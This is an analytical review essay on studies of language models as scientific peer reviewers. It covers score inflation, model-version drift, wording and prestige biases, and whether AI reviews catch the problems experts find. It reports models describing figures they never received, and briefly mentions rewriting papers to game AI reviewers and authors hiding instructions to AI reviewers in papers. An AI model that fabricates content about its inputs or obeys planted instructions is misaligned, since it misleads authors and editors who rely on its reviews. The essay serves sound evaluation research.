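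The correlations in *Review Arcade* are also hard to interpret. Hatzel and colleagues compared each model's score with whichever human score was closest to it. If two reviewers gave a paper a 2 and a 4, a model that picked either score at random would count as a perfect match. This inflates the best model's correlation of 0.28 relative to the 0.26 between two people, which has no such advantage. The human error of 0.25 is also a poor benchmark because it seems to include reviewers compared with themselves. It falls to 0.04 on rejected papers, nearly all of which had one review.

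### How far off the scores are

Most models score papers higher than people do, but the size of the gap varies enormously. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared twelve models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Llama 3.3 70B was the most generous, by 1.5 to 2.4 points depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 was half a point harsher than people at both ICLR conferences. Here are some of the gaps on roughly ten-point scales:

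| Test | Papers | Model | Average difference from human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | ICLR 2025, three quarters accepted | Llama 3.3 70B | +1.8 |
| Li and colleagues | ICLR 2025, three quarters accepted | GPT-5.4 | −0.5 |
| Baumann and colleagues | ICLR 2026, random | GPT-5.1 | +3.0 |
| Baumann and colleagues | ICLR 2026, random | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.8 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | ICLR 2026, random | GPT-5 | +2.5 |
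| Fichtl and colleagues | ICLR 2026, random | Llama 4 Scout | +3.6 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | ICLR 2026, random | Qwen3-VL | +3.6 |

Asking models to be strict doesn't reliably prevent inflated scores. Baumann and colleagues told the models to keep "incredibly high standards", but GPT-5.1 gave an average of 7.3 to papers that people had scored at 4.3.

Part of the difference between the studies comes from the choice of papers, because models overrate weak papers more than strong ones. In Fichtl and colleagues' test, GPT-5 scored accepted papers 2.1 points too high and rejected papers 2.8 points too high. Llama 4 Scout scored accepted papers 2.8 points too high and rejected papers 4.4 points too high. A sample made up mostly of accepted papers, like Li and colleagues' from ICLR 2025, therefore shows less inflation than a random sample. The human scores for 2026 are also first-round scores,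 which tend to be a little lower than final ones.

Li and colleagues describe the overrating of weak papers as a systematic flaw of the models, and Zhu, Xiong and colleagues had reported the same pattern in *When Your Reviewer Is an LLM* (2025). But some overrating is unavoidable, because a paper with a very low human score has often been unlucky with its reviewers. At ICLR 2026, the average scores of two separate panels of four reviewers would correlate at about 0.47, so a paper that one panel put two points below the mean would, on average, be only about 0.9 points below it with a second panel. By the same test, the second panel would be "overrating" the paper by about a point. Llama's 4.4 points are far more than this, but studies that sort papers by their human scores need to compare the models with a second group of people to determine how much of the pattern is a flaw in the models.

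Models also use less of the scale than human reviewers do. In *PRAIB*, DeepSeek-V3 gave 59% of papers a score of 8 with one prompt and 93% with another, while human reviewers gave an 8 about 10% of the time. The newest models do the same. ICLR 2027 uses a scale from 1 to 4, and Guo's twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, compared with 60 of 72 reviews by people.

GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave 23 of 24 papers in one sample a rating of 2, which discards information that the models have. On a small set of papers from ICLR 2026, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51. Their percentile estimates for the same papers had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72. Percentile estimates are therefore a better choice than conference ratings for ranking papers with these models.

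### New versions, new thresholds

An acceptance threshold that works for one version of a model may be useless for the next. Guo gave the same papers to five versions of Claude Opus, all released between February and September 2026, and counted how many got a 3 or a 4, the ratings on the accept side:

| Reviewer | Share of papers rated 3 or 4 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
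| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

This sample has only about two dozen papers, but the share also fell by 52 points between Opus 4.6 and 5.5 on 183 randomly drawn submissions. Google's models became harsher by a similar amount between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The rankings changed much less. On 57 other papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and 5.5 correlated at 0.73.

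Guo tried to bring the two versions' scores closer together by stating in the instructions that the conference accepts about 30% of submissions and that roughly the top 30% should get a 3 or a 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6 went up to 92%. The instruction may have failed because a model that reads one paper at a time has no direct way to determine which papers are in the top 30%. Setting the threshold afterwards, from the scores of many papers, would avoid this problem, but someone would have to repeat it for every new version.

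To find out where the harshness came from, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from Opus 4.6's and Opus 5.5's reviews and had each model rate the papers from the remaining text. The share of 3s and 4s was 35 percentage points lower with Opus 5.5's comments than with Opus 4.6's, averaged over the two raters. The drop was the same when GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote neither set of reviews, did the rating. So a large part of the change was in the criticism itself. Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6.

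A new version of a model doesn't always change the average score. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 276 finance papers, and their average scores were 81.92 and 81.93 out of 100. But GPT-5 scored 58% of the papers higher than GPT-4o did and 41% of them lower, so applying a score threshold could have led to different verdicts on individual papers.

### Predicting acceptance

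Models predict acceptance less accurately than a paper's average human score, although the human scores helped determine the decision. Fichtl and colleagues emphasise that GPT-5 scored accepted papers only 0.87 points higher than rejected ones on average, compared with a difference of 1.53 for the human averages. But GPT-5's scores also varied less within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the published averages and spreads correspond to AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for the human averages, a smaller gap than the difference in points suggests. Llama 4 Scout gave rejected papers a slightly higher average score than accepted ones.

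Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, looked at both acceptance and presentation tiers. They took 100 orals, 100 posters and 100 rejected papers from ICLR 2026, matched by topic, and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review each paper once. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but none clearly separated orals from posters:

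| | Median, rejected | Median, posters | Median, orals | p-value, posters against orals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 | 0.81 |
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 | 0.000000003 |

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez don't report AUCs, but they can be calculated from the Mann–Whitney tests. The AUC is the test statistic U divided by the number of possible pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. The published statistics and p-values are consistent with each other only if the tests used 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, half of the stated sample. If so, the AUC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human average.

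The models' failure to pick out the orals is weaker evidence against them than it looks. Each model gave one score on a six-level scale, while the human score is an average of several scores and can take many more values. The area chairs could also see the human scores when they recommended papers for talks. People find this distinction hard too when they judge independently. The two independent NeurIPS 2021 committees chose almost entirely different papers for talks and spotlights.

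Some newer models seem poor at identifying outstanding work. Guo tested them on papers that had won awards at major conferences, leaving out any that a model recognised. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 16 of the 20 award papers a score of 1 or 2, and its median percentile for them was 56.5, the same as for ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon's median percentile was 77 for award papers and 58 for ordinary submissions.

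Baumann and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews submitted to ICLR 2026. Average human scores predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and average AI scores did so with an AUC of 0.710. Both sets of scores date from the start of the discussion, according to *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026). But the AI scores came from unknown models and prompts, and ICLR flagged reviews that a language model had probably written, which may have led area chairs to discount them.

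The number of reviews averaged also affects these correlations. Based on the published totals, papers in this comparison had an average of about 2.5 human reviews and 1.4 AI-generated ones. The average human score correlated with the decision at 0.53, and the average AI score at 0.36. If scores from two reviews of the same paper, both human or both AI, correlate at about 0.18, a single human score would correlate with the decision at about 0.37 and a single AI score at about 0.31. More than half of the gap would then come from averaging more human reviews. These data don't show whether the rest reflects human reviewers' better judgment or their greater influence on the area chair.

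### Getting the same score twice

Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested whether models reproduce their own scores. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, they had models review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. GPT-6 Sol was the most consistent, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for a little over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

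GPT-6 Sol gave 56.5% of papers the same score in all ten runs, which Voss treats as a failure at a reviewer's most basic task. This is a demanding standard, because a single different score makes a paper count as inconsistent. If each of the remaining papers received only two neighbouring scores, two runs chosen at random would agree on between 76% and 91% of papers, depending on how the scores were split.

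Other tests also found moderate variation. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review ten papers ten times each. Scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. By comparison, different human reviewers' scores for the same paper at ICLR 2025 had a standard deviation of about 1.4. In *Review Arcade*, the four open models gave at least one different score across three runs for 40.5% of papers.

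This variation matters for a paper near the threshold, but it has little effect on how well a model ranks papers overall. In Guo's test, percentiles from two runs of the same Claude Opus version correlated at 0.87 for one version and 0.94 for another. When two runs correlate at 0.9, averaging many runs raises the model's correlation with human scores by only about 5% over a single run.

### Different models, similar reviews

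Averaging the scores of different models helps less than averaging those of different people, because the models make more similar judgments. In Baumann and colleagues' trial, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 with each other and, on average, at 0.19 with a single human reviewer's. Averaging the two models' scores would raise the correlation with the human reviewer to about 0.22. If the models' scores correlated with each other at only 0.14, as two people's did, it would rise to about 0.25.

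Their comments were similar as well. Baumann and colleagues turned each review into a vector with an OpenAI model, so that texts with similar meaning and wording get similar vectors, and measured the cosine similarity between them:

| Reviews compared | People | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.658 | 0.835 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

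The difference is largest for the weaknesses and questions, where a second reviewer is supposed to notice something new. The models also reused stock questions. The phrase "How does the method handle" appeared in 22% of Claude's reviews, while no phrase of six or more words appeared in even 1% of human reviews.

The trial probably exaggerates the effect, because both models were given the same prompt and detailed format. The AI-generated reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 came from many prompts and probably several models, and they differed much less from other reviews. Fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for all other reviews. The similarity measure also can't distinguish two reviews that make the same criticism from two that make different criticisms in the same style.

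### Why the studies disagree

The prompt alone can change a model from one of the best in a study to one of the worst. On accepted papers in *Review Arcade*, GPT-5.4-mini had an error of 0.58 with its best prompt, among the lowest of any model, but its average over five prompts was 0.88, tied for the highest. Hatzel and colleagues found no prompt that worked best for every model. They also picked each model's best prompt using the same papers they tested it on, so the best-prompt results are somewhat optimistic. *PRAIB* compared the scores each model gave under two prompts. GPT-5's scores were fairly consistent on ICLR papers (α = 0.76), but for the other models the agreement was near zero or negative.

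Models and human reviewers also often see different versions of a paper. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) points out that studies based on accepted papers, like the 2024 test of The AI Scientist's reviewer, often use revised manuscripts. A model then looks lenient or careless for not mentioning problems already fixed in revision. Most studies also leave out the figures.

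Models' memory of papers is a growing problem for tests that use papers with public decisions. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of decided ICLR 2026 papers, and it named the first author of 27 of them and gave no wrong names. Claude Opus 4.6 said it recognised 11 decided papers and recommended accepting all of them, when about 5 would have been expected. Some of this recognition may be false, since Opus 4.6 also said it recognised papers that first appeared months after its release. But recognition, real or false, may lead a model to score a paper more generously.

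Many apparent contradictions between studies disappear when models are compared by generation. Results from the open models that gave nearly every paper an 8 are a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra, which gives nearly every paper a 2. To test the late-2026 models on decisions they can't know, Guo has registered predictions for up to 1,000 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions. ICLR is due to decide on them on December 16.

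## Which surface features change the scores?

A model's scores can agree well with human reviewers' scores and still depend on features that have little to do with the research, such as how often the authors write "may". Agreement tests can't detect this because each paper appears in only one version. Researchers therefore run counterfactual tests, in which the same model separately reviews two versions of a paper that differ in one feature. If the research is the same in both versions, a consistent difference in scores must come from that feature.

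### What a fair test needs

Scores also change by chance. Hatzel and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, review 984 unchanged papers a second time. The score rose for 27% of the papers and fell for 28%. A fair test of an edit therefore has to compare rises with falls, because about a quarter of scores can rise even when nothing has changed. The usual method is a sign test, which leaves out ties and checks whether one version gets the higher score more often than expected by chance.

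Keeping the research fixed is hard when a model rewrites a paper, because the model may repair a gap in the argument or drop a caveat. Comparing two rewrites by the same model is safer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting may itself affect the score. Automatic measures of similarity help only a little, because a small edit can reverse a finding. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* gives an example of an error that changes "improves" to "degrades" in a sentence about accuracy and leaves nearly all of the text as it was.

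The feature also has to be irrelevant to the quality of the work. An author's university is clearly irrelevant, but wording is a harder case because "our method improves accuracy" and "our method may improve accuracy" are different claims.

### Confident and cautious wording

*Style over Substance?*, from October 2026, applies this method to 504 ICLR 2026 papers, 12 accepted and 12 rejected from each of the conference's 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5 rewrote every paper in four ways: as a native English speaker might write it, as an experienced non-native speaker might write it, with more confidence, and with less. Each version had to be grammatical and keep every claim, number and citation. Three proprietary models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three open models then reviewed the versions one at a time, without author names.

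All six models gave practically the same overall scores to native and non-native wording. Four rated the native version slightly higher for clarity, which wording arguably should affect. The rewrites were different enough for a biased reviewer to react to them. When the prompt told GPT-5.5 to give substantial weight to linguistic style, it gave the native version the higher score 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. Human reviewers may be less neutral. *Style over Substance?* cites an experiment by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020), who found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it is in non-native-like English. However, nobody has tested people and models on the same rewrites.

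Confidence made a difference with all six models:

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Average difference, in points out of 10 | Only the confident version accepted | Only the cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 0.14 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 0.41 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 0.22 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
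| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 0.51 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.31 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 0.78 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

A paper counts as accepted if its score is above 4.5. Claude's decisions changed often partly because its average score was close to this threshold. Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper far above it, so their decisions hardly ever changed even though their scores did. Gemini's decisions changed for a quarter of the papers, but most of that was noise, since they also changed for 22% of the papers when the versions differed only in native and non-native wording, and those changes went equally in both directions.

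All six models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence. So the wording affected their ratings of the science as well as the writing.

*Style over Substance?* concludes that the reviewers "systematically reward confident rhetoric", but its results mostly show a penalty for heavy hedging. The original papers had 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" or "suggests") per thousand words. The confident versions had 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. In a 6,000-word paper, that is about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 80 in the cautious one. All six models scored the cautious version below the original. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident version significantly above it, and GPT-5.5's gain was just 0.07 points. Claude and Gemini scored it below the original. (The rewrites also left out all references to appendices, so they differ from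 the originals in more than style.)

Further tests with the three proprietary models support the same conclusion. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered all three models' scores. Removing boosters (words such as "clearly" that stress certainty) lowered only Claude's scores. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered the scores from all three models, perhaps because the combination reads oddly. An author who already writes normally would therefore gain little by sounding bolder, but could receive lower scores by hedging every sentence.

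It is debatable how much of this penalty is bias. In one of the paper's sample rewrites, "we therefore evaluate" becomes "we therefore attempt to assess", which could make a reasonable reader wonder whether the attempt succeeded. An automatic check of factual consistency scored the cautious versions 0.895 out of 1 and the confident ones 0.965. Removing hedges and boosters raised the cautious versions' score to 0.935, so hedging explains only part of the gap. But the tables and numbers were meant to stay the same, and a careful reviewer could have judged the evidence from those. Having people review both versions would show whether they also score the cautious ones lower.

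Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores were among the most affected by wording, but they also agreed best with human scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the mean of a paper's human reviewers, leaving one reviewer out, averaged 0.882 for the original papers, compared with 0.835 for the left-out reviewer. Both results can hold because an agreement of 0.882 still leaves a typical error of about one point out of ten, which is larger than the average wording effect of 0.41 points. A model can also do well on this measure by staying close to the average score, as the earlier comparison with constant guesses showed. Sonnet's AUC of 0.71 for acceptance is better evidence that it can tell papers apart, but it doesn't rule out a wording bias either.

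### Rewriting papers to raise their scores

Having a language model rewrite a paper can raise its score from AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 the full source text of each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, along with an AI-generated review, and told it to aim for a 10 from the reviewers. The model rewrote each paper in a single pass for about 25 cents, and an AI reviewer scored the result. Across all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the average gain was 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Increases outnumbered decreases for every reviewing model.

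Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and describe the changes as cosmetic. Hatzel and colleagues object that the prompt didn't limit the model to cosmetic changes and may even have encouraged larger ones. The published prompts support this objection, since they instruct the model to resolve every weakness, add missing comparisons and methodological details, and analyse the existing results in more depth. Baumann and colleagues concede that some edits were substantive, but say these were mostly invented material, such as interpretations the experiments don't support.

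If the model reviewers gave higher scores for invented interpretations, that is a worse problem than favouring polished prose. But if part of the gain came from clearer explanations or added citations, that part would be deserved, because those changes would improve the paper for human readers too. Without human reviews of both versions, we can't divide the 0.45 points between these causes.

The changes in vocabulary don't explain the gain well either. The rewritten papers contained more emphatic words, such as "robust", but also more hedges. In *Style over Substance?*, more hedging lowered scores. Unless the models in the two studies react to hedges differently, some other change in the rewritten papers must have outweighed the effect of the added hedges.

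Hatzel and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment on 984 computational linguistics papers. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed a paper, proposed edits in response to its review, and repeated this for ten rounds. A second copy of the model checked that each edit was of a permitted type. The constrained prompt allowed only superficial edits. The default prompt was based on Baumann and colleagues' prompt but left out the instructions that could lead to larger changes. The adversarial prompt allowed anything that might help, including made-up results.

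| Condition | Score rose | Score unchanged | Score fell | Rises minus falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27.1% | 44.7% | 28.2% | −1.0 |
| Default | 30.6% | 44.1% | 25.3% | +5.3 |
| Adversarial | 35.6% | 35.9% | 28.5% | +7.1 |
| Constrained | 36.0% | 41.7% | 22.4% | +13.6 |

The paper's abstract highlights that 36% of papers scored higher after editing. Since 27% scored higher without any edits, the constrained edits added only about nine percentage points to the share that rose and cut the share that fell by about six. The effect was larger for rejected papers, whose scores rose in 42% of cases and fell in 19%.

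The default condition, which leaves out the instructions that invite larger changes, comes closest to testing the objection. Its effect was too small to pass Hatzel and colleagues' significance threshold. This fits the idea that Baumann and colleagues' gain came partly from changes in content, but it doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different reviewing models, papers and editing procedures.

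Surprisingly, the strictest prompt worked best, possibly because the constrained editor often reorganised text while the default editor mostly clarified individual passages. Hatzel and colleagues acknowledge that reorganising can amount to substantial restructuring, so even the constrained gains may reflect better papers. The adversarial editor was allowed to fabricate but rarely did. It mostly added methodological detail, so its modest gain is weak evidence of how much fabrication would raise scores. The same model was both editor and reviewer throughout, whereas an author would not normally know which model will review the paper.

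In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, two GPT models did the rewriting, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. This would be expected if models favour text from their own family, but testing that would also require a Claude rewriter. The evidence that AI reviewers favour machine-written papers in general is mixed. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that papers written by language models scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher than matched human papers, but the paired papers contained different research, so this was not a counterfactual test.

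As a check, *LLM-REVal* collected two human judgments on each of the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers' scores most favoured the machine-written paper. People preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (57%) and the machine-written one in 10 (33%), a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the pairs with the largest gaps also selects for cases where the AI reviewers are most likely to be wrong.

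*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) subtracted each paper's human rating from its AI rating to account for differences in quality. By this measure, the AI reviewers did not noticeably favor 60 ICLR 2025 papers written with AI help over 480 human-written ones. Sixty papers are too few to rule out a small preference, and writing with AI help is a much weaker treatment than having a model write the whole paper.

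Some authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which can raise scores considerably and which most conferences forbid.

### Names, universities and careers

ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but many journals don't, and neither do preprint sites. Researchers can easily run a counterfactual test by changing the name or university and leaving the rest of the paper alone. Most of the published tests use models from 2024 or early 2025, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

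In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 ICLR 2025 papers, each with one invented author, whom they listed in turn at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. For papers that ICLR had accepted, GPT-4o mini scored the paper higher with the highly ranked university in 15% of comparisons and with the lower-ranked one in 6%. The rest were ties. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite had the largest gap, 25% against 7%, and Llama 3.1 70B had one of the smallest, 1.7% against 1.1%. One AI review described the authors' Carnegie Mellon affiliation as "a good sign".

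Macharla Vasu and colleagues also argue that the models have a stronger, hidden bias. Instead of the single score a model gives, they calculated a "soft" rating,

Σ rᵢ × P(rᵢ),

where P(rᵢ) is the probability that the model assigns to the score rᵢ. For accepted papers, Ministral 8B's ordinary scores favoured the highly ranked university in 4.3% of comparisons, and its soft ratings did so in 68.6%. The jump looks dramatic, but it comes almost entirely from breaking ties. Soft ratings have two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. The lower-ranked university's share also rose, from 1.5% to 26.6%. If we leave out ties, the highly ranked university got the higher rating in 74% of the ordinary comparisons and 72% of the soft ones. The soft ratings show that the preference extends to many more papers, but it is no more one-sided, and the differences may be tiny.

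Information about the author's career had a larger effect. Several models, including GPT-4o mini, scored an accepted paper higher for a senior researcher than for an undergraduate in more than a quarter of cases, and rarely did the reverse. A record of 100 publications at leading venues, compared with none, raised the score in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the model. Gender had small effects that differed in direction between models.

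*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* seems to contradict the results on universities. On 165 ICLR 2026 papers, Qwen2.5-VL gave average scores of 7.43 without names, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones. Pixtral-Large's averages were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The obscure institutions were fictitious, so the models can't have learned anything about their reputations.

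The two studies' results are closer than they look, because one counts wins and the other averages scores. If GPT-4o mini's unequal scores usually differed by one point, its split of 15% against 6% would change the average by about 0.09 points. The other study found gaps of 0.06 and 0.05 points between prestigious and obscure affiliations. An effect this small would rarely matter except for a paper right at the threshold, and it is smaller than the effect of heavy hedging on any of the six models above.

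The remaining audits also found small effects. *Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o mini about ten published papers with randomly assigned names and universities. Less prestigious universities lowered the quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as editor and 0.6% when it acted as reviewer. They also raised its rejection rate as reviewer from 6.7% to 7.2%. With this many responses, even a very small effect is detectable, but ten papers that were all good enough for a leading journal provide little evidence about borderline submissions.

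In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o review 500 papers and used a second model to turn the reviews into ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from 36.8% to about 41% when the papers carried the names of famous universities, companies or researchers.

Human reviewers have this bias too. Howell and colleagues cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding authors' names lowered the acceptance rate for authors from top-ranked institutions. But their own experiment included no human reviewers, so they can't tell whether the model's bias is larger or smaller than people's.

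Howell and colleagues recommend hiding authors' identities from models, and argue that this is more reliable with a model than with people because a model has only the text it is given. But in their own preparations, GPT-4o mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers even with the names removed, probably because it had learned about earlier versions in training. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. Newer models may be harder to blind, since Claude Opus 5.5 recognised some papers from their titles alone in Guo's test.

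### Length, admitted limitations and missing pages

Models give longer papers higher scores. Ye and colleagues sorted 1,000 papers into six groups by length, and the share with positive ratings rose from the shortest group to the longest. *MMReview* (2025) found the same trend whether models read the text or images of the pages. It also found that human scores did not rise with length in the same way.

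Neither study changed the length of a paper, so neither shows that length itself raises the score. Longer papers may contain more experiments, and accepted papers tend to be longer. In Hatzel and colleagues' data, accepted papers cluster around 7,500 words, while rejected ones are spread almost evenly between 4,000 and 9,000. The mismatch with human scores in *MMReview* suggests that models weight length too heavily, but a proper test would be to pad a paper with text that adds nothing and see whether its score goes up.

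Models also repeat the limitations that authors admit. In one of the few direct comparisons with people, Ye and colleagues studied reviews of 500 papers with an explicit discussion of limitations. GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the admitted limitations 4.5 times as much as human reviews did, and three open models also repeated them more than human reviewers did. Ye and colleagues warn that authors could exploit this by admitting a minor flaw, such as a missing dataset, and having the extra experiment ready by the time the reviews arrive.

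The comparison doesn't show that this would work. Human reviewers may notice the same limitations but see no point in repeating what the authors already wrote. Ye and colleagues also didn't add or remove limitations, so their data can't show whether admitting one changes the score or draws attention away from a more serious problem.

In one experiment, they gave three GPT-4o reviewing systems only a paper's title, then its title, abstract and introduction, and then the whole paper. The systems were Liang and colleagues' 2023 reviewer, the 2024 AI Scientist reviewer, and AgentReview, which simulates several people involved in reviewing.

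| What the model received | Liang and colleagues' reviewer | The AI Scientist's reviewer | AgentReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 4.35 | 2.96 | 4.83 |
| Title, abstract and introduction | 5.11 | 3.36 | 5.76 |
| Whole paper | 5.34 | 3.41 | 5.82 |

Including the methods and results raised the average score by at most 0.23 points. A conference reviewer would reject a paper without any experiments, but these systems scored it almost the same as a complete paper. Liang and colleagues' reviewer praised the "novel methodology" of an empty document, though the other two systems detected that it was empty.

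The systems may have used the rest of the paper even though the averages were similar, because good results could have raised some scores while bad results lowered others. The AI Scientist reviewer's scores show some sign of this, with a published spread of 0.28 for titles alone and 0.91 for whole papers. But the spread was already 0.80 with only the title, abstract and introduction, so most of the variation appeared before the model had read any experiments. Comparing each paper's score from those three parts with its score from the whole text would show how much the experiments changed the verdict.

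*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* instructed models to write "not assessable" when they had no figures, but half of the reviews written from the text alone described figures anyway. Supplying the figures raised Qwen2.5-VL's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral-Large's by 0.1 to 0.2, for clear rejects as well as clear accepts. If the models had been judging what the figures showed, some of the weak papers would probably have lost points.

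## Do the reviews find the problems that experts find?

Two reviewers may both give a paper a 4, one because a proof is wrong and the other because the notation is confusing. A test of score agreement would count this as a perfect match, but the authors would get different advice. A reviewer can also find the right problems and still reach the wrong verdict by misjudging how serious they are.

Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, found both kinds of failure in four public reviewing systems. He used language models to match each system's criticisms of 48 AI safety papers with those in the official reviews. The papers came from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and half had been accepted. Two of the systems correctly rejected a paper that the area chair had rejected because of three problems in the text. The AI Scientist's 2024 reviewer, running on Claude Opus, found all three problems, while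 OpenAIReview, running on the same model, found none and concentrated on notation.

| System and model | Official criticisms found (rejected papers) | Decisive problems found (rejected papers) | Own criticisms presented as decisive (accepted papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues' reviewer, Claude Opus | 44% | 68% | 49% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, Claude Opus | 44% | 65% | 36% |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus | 17% | 22% | 37% |
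| Liang and colleagues' reviewer, GPT-4o | 25% | 26% | 25% |
| The AI Scientist's reviewer, GPT-4o | 22% | 37% | 55% |

With Claude Opus, The AI Scientist's reviewer found about two thirds of the decisive problems but also rejected 92% of the accepted papers. In one case, an official reviewer noted that a paper's main measure lacked formal validation, and the area chair considered the issue resolved. Liang and colleagues' system reported the same issue as a fatal flaw.

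Some of these "fatal flaws" may be real. Jin assumes that an accepted paper has no decisive problems, but a second committee would reject many accepted papers. For most of the systems, a language model also had to infer from the wording whether a criticism was meant to be decisive, so an emphatic style could inflate the last column. But an author reading the review also has only its wording to judge by. Liang and colleagues' reviewer, running on Claude Opus, presented about half of its criticisms as decisive for both accepted papers (49%) and rejected ones (52%), which gives the author little idea of what to fix first.

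### Expert ratings of single criticisms

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who studied reviewing at ICML.) The papers came from *Nature* and its sister journals, mostly *Nature Communications*, and covered the physical, biological and health sciences. The AI reviewers were agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Like the human reviewers, they read the manuscripts as first submitted. They could open the supplementary files, inspect the code and search the web, and each could make up to five criticisms per paper.

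The scientists, each matched to the paper's subfield, judged every criticism on three points:

- **Correctness:** whether its main point was right and clearly stated.
- **Significance:** if it was correct, whether it was "significant" (an insightful concern that would meaningfully improve the paper if addressed), "marginally significant" (such as a typo) or "not significant" (better left out of the review).
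- **Evidence:** if it was at least marginally significant, whether the reviewer had supported it well enough.

Significance here means how useful a criticism is for improving the paper. A criticism can be highly significant even if the paper's results matter little to science.

The scientists also chose the best and the worst human reviewer of each paper. In the results below, the last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, well supported and at the highest level of significance:

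| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct criticisms were more often important. Its lead of about 12 percentage points on the combined measure is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the leads of Claude and Gemini are not.

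The combined measure depends mostly on significance, the rating on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they chose the same level of significance 60% of the time, and the published agreement statistics imply that chance would give about 42%. This disagreement adds noise but doesn't obviously favour either side.

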